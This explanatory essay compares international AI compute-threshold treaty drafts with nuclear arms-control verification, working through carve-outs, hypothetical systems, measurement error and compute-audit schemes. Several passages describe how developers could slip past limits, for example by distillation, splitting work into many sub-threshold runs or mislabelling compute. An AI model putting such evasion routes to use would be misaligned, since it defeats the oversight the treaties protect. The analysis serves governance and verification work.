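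Scher and colleagues define AI broadly, as any computer system whose work involves thinking, planning or learning, or which acts on the physical, social or online world. They concede that this may be too broad, since the definition should not cover spellcheckers. But they fear that a definition limited to today's machine learning would encourage researchers to develop methods outside it. The breadth does little harm if compute thresholds determine which duties apply, because a spellchecker needs far less than 10²² FLOP. The broad definition would not help against a new method that produced a dangerous system with very little compute, and they acknowledge that the agreement would then have to change.

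MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice of thresholds. The paper would prefer to limit abilities directly, but a developer can measure these only after training, when it may be too late to contain the model. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. The paper compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. The proposed limit is therefore below the training compute of some models that were near the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars at 2025 prices.

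The low figure also leaves a margin for improvements in training methods. The draft assumes that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, and it expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into effect. By then, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a system as capable as one that took 3 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025. At that rate, after a little more than four years, an unmonitored run of 10²² FLOP would match what a 10²⁴ run could produce at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which is probably its most controversial part.

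The lower threshold, 10²² operations, is set high enough that a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed it by accident. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, take about a week to perform that many operations and would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

By the formula for false alarms, requiring licenses for runs that cost about ten thousand dollars seems extreme. MIRI's position depends on *b* being very large. If human extinction counts as a loss of 10¹⁶ dollars and stopping a harmless run costs 10 million dollars, a ban is worthwhile whenever the chance of extinction is above one in a billion. Nobody can estimate a chance that small, so the formula then cannot help choose between thresholds of 10²⁴ and 10²³.

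A ban could also do very great harm. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement could help authoritarian governments, though they think the present course carries a greater risk of this. They would also let countries disrupt a forbidden project if sanctions failed. Someone who thought enforcement could start a war between nuclear powers would have to count that risk against the ban. The disagreement would then be mostly about how likely each catastrophe is, and changing the compute threshold would not settle it.

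### The carve-outs in the draft

The draft's technical body may authorise "carveouts" for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A carve-out can permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption that the inspectors will approve smaller runs. These are mainly purpose exemptions, but the treaty article on them contains no test for which purposes qualify. The Director-General, who heads the technical body, decides, and the United States and China can each veto the decision.

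*Article IV*, a version of the draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has different voting rules from the November paper. It requires a two-thirds majority of the governing council for a carve-out, so the ban stays in place if the council does not act, whereas under the paper's rules the carve-out stays in place. For ordinary runs, however, the website version lets a developer proceed if the authority does not respond within 30 days or ask for more time, while the paper requires written approval from both inspectors.

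The two versions also differ in who sees sensitive information. In the website version, the authority keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation. In the paper, it shares this information with the American and Chinese governments so that each can check for itself. Inspectors may not take data away from the site, but American companies would still have to let Chinese officials monitor their training runs, and Chinese companies would have to let American officials do the same. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

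A much simpler exemption lets people keep using existing models, however much compute went into training them. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Nobody can delete every copy of published weights the way navies scrapped battleships under the Washington Naval Treaty.

### Five invented systems

The draft's thresholds are easiest to judge by applying them to cases. Suppose the agreement is in force and developers plan the following five systems.

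| System | Compute | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Protein model | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden, unless a medical carve-out exempts it |
| Driving model | 3 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden until the technical body grants a carve-out |
| Small model distilled from a larger one | 1.2 × 10²³ for the student, 1.6 × 10²⁴ for the teacher's text | Probably missed by the ban, but needs approval |
| Four runs, later combined | 9 × 10²³ each | Missed by the ban on a literal reading, but each needs approval |
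| Open-weight model with heavy further training | 5 × 10²³ of further training | Forbidden |

The protein model only predicts how changes to a protein affect its shape. It is unlikely to lead to superintelligence, so the ban is too broad here. An exemption for medical technology could correct this, but that label would not distinguish a model that designs vaccines from one that designs toxins, so the technical body would have to examine the model itself.

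The driving model has a better claim to an exemption because the draft mentions self-driving vehicles by name, but its developer still has to wait for an authorisation. The scope of that authorisation is harder to settle. If the company first trains a general model on text and video and then adapts it to driving, the first stage produces a model that could also write software. Exempting only training on driving data would avoid this problem, but the resulting model might drive worse.

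The third system is a student model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens written by a teacher model with 400 billion active parameters. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the formula 6 × *N* × *D*. Writing the text takes another 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would put the total above the ban's threshold. But *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It, like the November paper, defines a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters. Writing text does not change any parameters, so the teacher's compute probably does not count.

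The inspectors could still refuse the student, because the approved list covers methods of generating data as well as methods of training. They would have no chance to refuse a student with 1 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, which takes only 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the developer started with an old open-weight model instead of random parameters, the same 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP would count as further training and exceed the limit of 10²³. This makes some sense, since the old model already contains the results of earlier training.

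In the fourth case, a developer trains four specialised models, using 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, and then merges them by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no compute. The draft's limits apply to a "training run", but it does not define when several runs count as one. Inspectors who saw four similar requests from one company could refuse them, so the gap matters more just below 10²² FLOP, where a developer could divide the same work into 400 runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP without asking anyone. Combining so many separately trained models usually works much worse than training one large model, which protects against this evasion better than the draft's wording does. Drafters could close the gap by adding up the compute of all runs that contribute to the same model.

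The draft handles the fifth case well. A company uses 5 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning to improve an open-weight model that predates the agreement. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on new training would allow this, but the separate limit on further training forbids it. That limit would probably also have stopped DeepSeek from turning V3 into R1, which took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, estimated from chip-hours. A developer could still use 9 × 10²² FLOP for further training with the inspectors' approval, or any amount for longer reasoning when the model runs, since that changes no parameters.

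The ban itself thus stops three of the five systems, and the draft may later exempt two of those. For the distilled and combined models, the outcome depends on what the inspectors approve. For those models, the draft works more like an open standard than a rule, and two rival governments decide how to apply it.

### Other treaties and the way out

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted an earlier treaty with the same central idea. Its global compute cap would ban the development of AI systems above a threshold the parties agreed on. The treaty also called for emergency plans and for negotiations on an international agency to enforce the cap.

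Another 2023 proposal, by Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis, would allow only a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) to develop advanced AI, while its member states enforced a moratorium on everyone else. This named exemption is unusual because it would permit the same activity the moratorium is meant to prevent, whereas START's negotiators mostly exempted old aircraft and unused launchers.

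Supporters of a joint project can argue that one secure and closely watched project is safer than a race, and that countries will accept a ban more readily if they share in the benefits. Scher and colleagues reject a joint project for now because nobody, including an international body, knows how to make such a system safe. Ending the race would give the consortium more time, but that alone would not provide the missing knowledge. Scher and colleagues do say that a globally monitored development project could help justify lifting the restrictions they propose later on.

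A treaty can also make the heavier duty conditional. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025 that development above a compute threshold should require audits of the model, the developer's security and its management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A developer whose harmless model crossed the threshold would then face an audit instead of losing the model, so the threshold could be lower than for a ban with the same benefit. However, much of the evidence would come from testing a model that already exists, which MIRI's researchers think may be too late.

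The effect of leaving an agreement also depends on what it requires. A country that leaves the 1988 launch agreement stops sending notices but gains no new missiles. A country that left a training ban could start a forbidden run as soon as it had the chips ready, and the November draft lets countries keep their chips. The draft acknowledges that this could leave other countries little time to respond. It envisions the ban lasting for decades if necessary, and suggests ending it only when researchers have solved safety problems reliably for years and broadly agree that their methods work.

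They also accept that governments are not ready for such an agreement, so their plan has stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Launch notices similarly preceded deep cuts in missiles. Such measures would be fairly new between China and the United States, the two countries at the centre of the plan. China told the United States before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, but no agreement between them required it to.

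## Verifying the threshold and the exemptions

Verifying a threshold with exemptions requires two separate checks. Inspectors have to establish whether a system exceeds the threshold, which they can usually measure, though not always precisely. If the owner claims an exemption, they also have to establish whether the system qualifies, which may depend on facts that no instrument can measure.

### Measuring nuclear tests against a limit of 150 kilotons

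The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, shows how much the first check depends on measurement error. It banned underground nuclear tests with yields above 150 kilotons after 31 March 1976. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, given as the weight of TNT that would release as much. The Hiroshima bomb's yield was about 15 kilotons.

Each country had to estimate the other's yields from seismic waves that it recorded thousands of kilometres away. If *M* is the magnitude calculated from the first waves to arrive and *Y* is the yield in kilotons, then approximately:

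*M* = *a* + *b* × log₁₀ *Y*

Seismologists find *a* and *b* from explosions whose yield they know. Published values are about 3.92 and 0.81 for the American test site in Nevada, and about 4.45 and 0.75 for the main Soviet site, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. With these values, a 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada but 6.1 at Semipalatinsk. The magnitude is lower in Nevada because the hotter rock deep under the site absorbs more of the seismic waves. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have estimated its yield at about 470 kilotons.

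The treaty's protocol required the two countries to exchange data on the geology of their test sites and the yields of some tests, so that each could calibrate its formula for the other's rock. But this exchange depended on ratification, and the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990. In the meantime both governments said they would observe the limit, but neither had the data it needed to check the other's compliance.

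In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests had probably broken the limit, but admitted that the evidence was ambiguous. The Soviet Union denied this and accused the United States of exceeding the limit too. American analysts had corrected for the difference in rock, but many seismologists thought the correction was too small. In 1986 the CIA changed its method, which reduced its estimates of large Soviet tests by about a fifth. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the estimates consistent with Soviet compliance.

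Even with the right formula, readings vary. Analysts often described distant seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that about 95 per cent of readings fall between half and twice the true yield. If readings are as likely to be too high as too low, a lawful test of 150 kilotons will give a reading above 300 about once in 40 times. A government that accepts one false accusation per 40 such tests would therefore have to wait for a reading above 300 before alleging a violation. The table shows how this changes with better measurements.

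| Error factor | Reading needed to show a violation (kilotons) | Chance that a test of 225 kilotons gives such a reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 21% |
| 1.5 | 225 | 50% |
| 1.3 | 195 | 86% |

With an error factor of 2, a country could exceed the limit by 50% in a test and still have about a four in five chance that the reading would not prove a violation. A series of tests gives better evidence. If ten tests had independent errors, the error factor for their average would be about 1.25, so an average reading of 187 kilotons would be enough to prove a violation. But averaging does not reduce an error that affects every reading, such as the wrong value for the rock. The dispute of the 1980s was mainly about an error of this kind.

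Because it is hard to design a bomb with an exact yield, the two governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them. They never set a number for "slight." Under this rule, even a perfect measurement of 155 kilotons would not have proved a violation.

In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured a test at the other country's site. The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened gave the yield to within about 30 per cent, according to American officials. A new protocol in 1990 let each side measure the other's tests from close by if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, and inspect the site if it was above 35. These rights depended on the yield the tester announced, so distant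 seismic stations were still needed to check the announcement. The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, a few weeks before the treaty took effect, so the United States never used the new rights at a Soviet test.

The same arithmetic applies to training compute. If an outsider can estimate a model's compute only to within a factor of three, an estimate below 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP does not show that the model exceeded a threshold of 10²⁵. Compute estimates can also have a consistent bias, like the one the rock under Nevada caused in yield estimates. Epoch AI notes that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. An analyst who assumed the efficiency of a final run for all of a company's research would therefore overestimate the compute used for research. Companies could reduce this error by running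 a computation of known size while inspectors recorded the power use and network traffic, much as the 1988 tests helped each side calibrate its methods.

### How START checked exemptions

Under START I, the second check was easier when an exempt aircraft looked different from a covered one. If a party claimed an aircraft was "not equipped" for a certain weapon, the Seventeenth Agreed Statement required distinguishing features that confirmed the claim. According to the US commentary, on the Federation of American Scientists' site, the parties added this statement after agreeing to reject a Soviet interpretation of the phrase. An exhibition let the other side examine the features on one aircraft, and inspectors could later look for them on others.

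Location provided a second kind of evidence. The Soviet naval reconnaissance aircraft that START exempted had to stay away from bomber bases, so one parked at such a base would have raised a question even if a satellite could not make out its details.

The old American B-52s confined to Davis-Monthan Air Force Base shared a design with bombers in service, but many were in too poor a condition for a normal inspection. Some had no landing gear, or no hydraulic pressure to open the bomb bay. Under the Tenth Agreed Statement, Soviet inspectors could count these aircraft and view them in their existing condition, but could not carry out the usual detailed inspection. A count was a reasonable substitute because a bomber without landing gear cannot fly a mission, and the count would reveal a missing one. The base also became open to further inspections whenever more than five bombers or former bombers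 had been there for over a week and the United States had not started to eliminate them.

Negotiators had more trouble when they could not see or measure the difference between a banned system and a permitted one. START banned nuclear weapons on aircraft other than aeroplanes if the aircraft had a range of 8,000 kilometres or more, but balloons and airships have no definite range because they can drift. The Ninth Agreed Statement in effect applied the ban to all balloons and airships. This made the ban broader than necessary, but that did not matter because neither side had much interest in putting nuclear weapons on balloons.

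The Threshold Test Ban Treaty exempted peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the United States and the Soviet Union had proposed using to dig canals or release natural gas. This exemption was also hard to verify because it depended on the purpose of the explosion. A peaceful explosion can give its designers information about weapons, and inspectors cannot determine its purpose from seismic readings. A companion treaty of 1976 therefore kept the exemption but limited each peaceful explosion to the same 150 kilotons, so that a country could not get a higher yield by claiming it.

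Inspectors could sometimes use an instrument when no visible feature distinguished a banned weapon from an allowed one. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but allowed the long-range SS-25, which carried one. An SS-25 canister could have held an SS-20, so inspectors at converted bases measured the neutrons coming through the canister wall. The parties agreed on no such method for sea-launched cruise missiles, so they relied on declarations.

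An AI model has no physical feature that shows its purpose, as a bomb bay does for a bomber. A military model and a hospital model can run on the same chips and may even have the same parameters, so inspectors have to rely mostly on records and people to determine what a model is for.

### What outsiders can see of a training run

Outsiders have a better chance of checking the threshold, because the number of chips at a site limits how much computation the site can perform in a given time. The next table assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling.

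| Cluster | Power | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 150 megawatts | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 2,000 chips | 3 megawatts | 4 years | 5 months | 2 weeks |

An inspector who knows that a site has only 2,000 such chips can rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP there in the past year. For the larger site, the chip count shows only that such a run was possible. Network traffic can help distinguish training from running a model for customers, because chips that train one model together exchange data constantly, whereas chips that run a model for customers can work in smaller groups. But traffic would not show whether the model was for drug discovery or for cyberattacks.

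Inspectors need records of how a site's owner used its chips to find out what the site did. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare and monitor any training run above a threshold. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint body would compare these with chip inventories. Future chips might also prove cryptographically how they were used without revealing the details of the training.

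Daley's main concern is that these records could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which facilities do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Better analysis of the records improves verification but also exposes more secrets, since the software that finds an undeclared run can also infer a company's schedule from its chip use. A government that fears this exposure will provide less data. The other side will then have more doubts about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement there can use to demand still more access.

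He therefore wants monitoring systems to have "filterability", which means they separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected party check what the inspectors took away. START achieved something similar by letting inspectors count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the design of each one. According to Daley, researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow AI verification tasks, but whether this would work against a hostile state is still conjecture.

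AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It argues that inspectors with company data, access to the hardware and the right to question staff could make unapproved runs extremely difficult to hide, like taking off from a runway unseen by air-traffic control. That is plausible for data centres the inspectors already know about. The comparison is weaker for other sites, because inspectors cannot examine hardware or question staff at a site they don't know exists.

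Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the early inspection system for nuclear material concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system. According to Baker, the strongest widely used verification systems for nuclear material, missiles and nuclear tests, including those for the INF Treaty, START and New START, have had no known major failures.

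This record is encouraging, but it rests on at most a few known attempts at serious violations and leaves out any that nobody detected. Detection can also be slow, as it was with Russia's 9M729 missile. The INF Treaty's inspections had ended seven years before the reported tests began, and the United States took another five years to raise the matter.

Baker thought that governments could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification if they prepared for it. They would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's secrets, and an initial verification system, even an incomplete one, whose powers they could extend quickly. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, American and Soviet inspectors visited intermediate-range missile sites before their governments accepted inspections of long-range missiles. Baker was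 writing about training on thousands of specialised chips, and he warned that governments might settle for less costly and less intrusive checks for AI because they gave AI security a lower priority. The incidents of 2026 have probably weakened that warning.

Daley draws a similar lesson from the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later used. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles of joint testing, because training methods change too fast for a process that long. Inspections would also have to be fast, because the larger cluster in the table could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in three days. A monthly report might arrive after the developer had trained the model and copied it elsewhere.

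### False alarms among 10,000 training runs

An accurate check can still produce mostly false alarms if few runs exceed the threshold. Suppose an agency automatically checks 10,000 training runs a year, of which 20 are above the threshold. If the check flags 90 per cent of those 20 and 1 per cent of the others, it flags 18 runs correctly and about 100 by mistake. For comparison, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030.

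The agency will get 18 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of alarms will be correct. If it treated every alarm as proof, it would accuse more than five innocent developers for each guilty one. Alarms are even less reliable if most developers are honest. If they declare 19 of the 20 large runs, only one undeclared large run remains among the 9,981 runs left to check, and the chance that any given alarm is correct falls below 1 per cent.

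An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look, so the number of inspections the parties allow matters. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven, though neither number followed from the science. In the first version of the example, with 18 correct alarms among 118, three randomly chosen inspections have a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one run above the threshold, and seven have a 70 per cent chance. If only one of 101 alarms is correct, even seven inspections will probably miss it.

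The 1963 negotiations failed to produce a complete test ban, and the resulting treaty left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley concludes that the standard of "adequate" verification is a political decision about how much doubt a government will accept, though technical evidence limits the plausible answers. Governments that want a compute threshold would have to decide how large an undeclared run the system must detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Otherwise, opponents could cite any remaining chance of evasion as proof that the agreement was unverifiable.

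The agency can make its alarms more reliable by first ruling out runs that are physically too small. If chip records show that 9,500 of the harmless runs took place on clusters that could not have reached the threshold in the time available, only the other 480 can cause false alarms. The check will then produce about five false alarms instead of 100, and 18 of 23 alarms will be correct. A second check that uses different evidence, such as interviews after an alarm from power data, also makes alarms more reliable. Repeating the first check may not, because a run that looks suspicious for an innocent reason will probably look suspicious again.

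### Watching only large clusters

Exempting small clusters from monitoring is safe only if dangerous models need large ones. Sam McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train casts doubt on this. backslashN called it really bad news for most proposed agreements that depend on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish improvements in training methods, assuming that monitors would watch every cluster large enough to use them. A commenter in the same discussion added that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

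Vladimir Nesov replied that the implications depend on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods have since cut the compute needed by about a factor of three. If so, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, or four years on the cluster of 2,000 chips. Anthropic has published nothing that confirms either reading.

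The disagreement is partly about timing. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a requirement of 10²⁶ FLOP falls to 10²⁵ in a little over two years. The smaller cluster could then perform the required computation in five months. A scheme that covers only the largest sites might therefore catch the most dangerous models now and miss equally dangerous ones a few years later. Its operators could start monitoring smaller clusters, but they would have to inspect many more sites and deal with more false alarms. Enforcing the draft treaty's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP requires monitoring small clusters from the start, because 2,000 chips can perform that much computation in two weeks.

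### Checking what the computing was for

A company can prove how many chips it has without proving what it used them for. Yet many plans to slow AI development would restrict research that makes models more capable and exempt research on safety. Anthropic has already adopted a small rule of this kind. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, but work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an issue of the Tech Trenches newsletter, which is critical of the company, objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt.

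*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) describes a way for others to check that line. An AI company would log all its computing in chip-hours. A log entry for research would include the owner, the type of chip, the time, and the code and data. An entry for a model in use would include the number of tokens and whether the output was later used for training. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI classifiers and human reviewers would label each piece of work as "capabilities" or not. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

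Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as compute with "any positive capabilities effects". This includes experiments to improve algorithms, generating training data, training more capable models, and work that improves both safety and capabilities. A study of how to make a model follow instructions more reliably would probably count, because a more reliable model is usually also more useful. The word "any" makes the exemption for other research harder to abuse, but a government cap on capabilities compute would also restrict some valuable safety research. Dean and Larsen concede that the definition is not crisp, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't make large gains in capability with the compute it labels as exempt.

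In their illustration, a company that is not slowing down uses 66 per cent of its compute for capabilities research. This includes 2 per cent that serves customers but produces output the company later uses for training. A company that is slowing down uses 20 per cent for capabilities research and 51 per cent for serving customers.

A company could leave work out of the log or label it wrongly, and Dean and Larsen say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 20 per cent for capabilities research might really be using 26 per cent. If it means 6 per cent of the capabilities figure, the true share would be at most about 21 per cent. Even with the larger error, an auditor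 could distinguish 20 per cent from 66, but could not enforce a cap of 20 per cent against a company that was really using 23.

The scheme also lets readers see part of the evidence, because the company would publish descriptions of, say, 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. If 10 per cent of the exempt compute had the wrong label, the chance that the 30 included at least one mislabelled project would be 96 per cent. If only 2 per cent did, the chance would be 45 per cent. But someone would still have to recognise the mistake from a short description, which would be hard for work close to the line between capabilities and exempt research.

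Much therefore depends on who the auditors are and what happens to a company that misreports. Dean and Larsen want companies to report the figures in financial disclosures or another channel with real liability, so that executives would check them before signing. Although sceptical, Tech Trenches believes Anthropic's claim that it delayed a training run this autumn, because the claim appears in the company's share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and let them monitor how it allocates its compute. The evaluators could ask researchers what an experiment was for, which a log can record only in the researchers' own words.

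A simpler rule would avoid classifying research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use all their compute for inference, which means running finished models, during a temporary pause. Inspectors would then only have to distinguish inference from training, which chip records and network traffic can help them do. But the rule could not exempt safety research that requires training. It would also have to limit what companies do with their models' outputs, because text a model produces in ordinary use can become training data once the pause ends.
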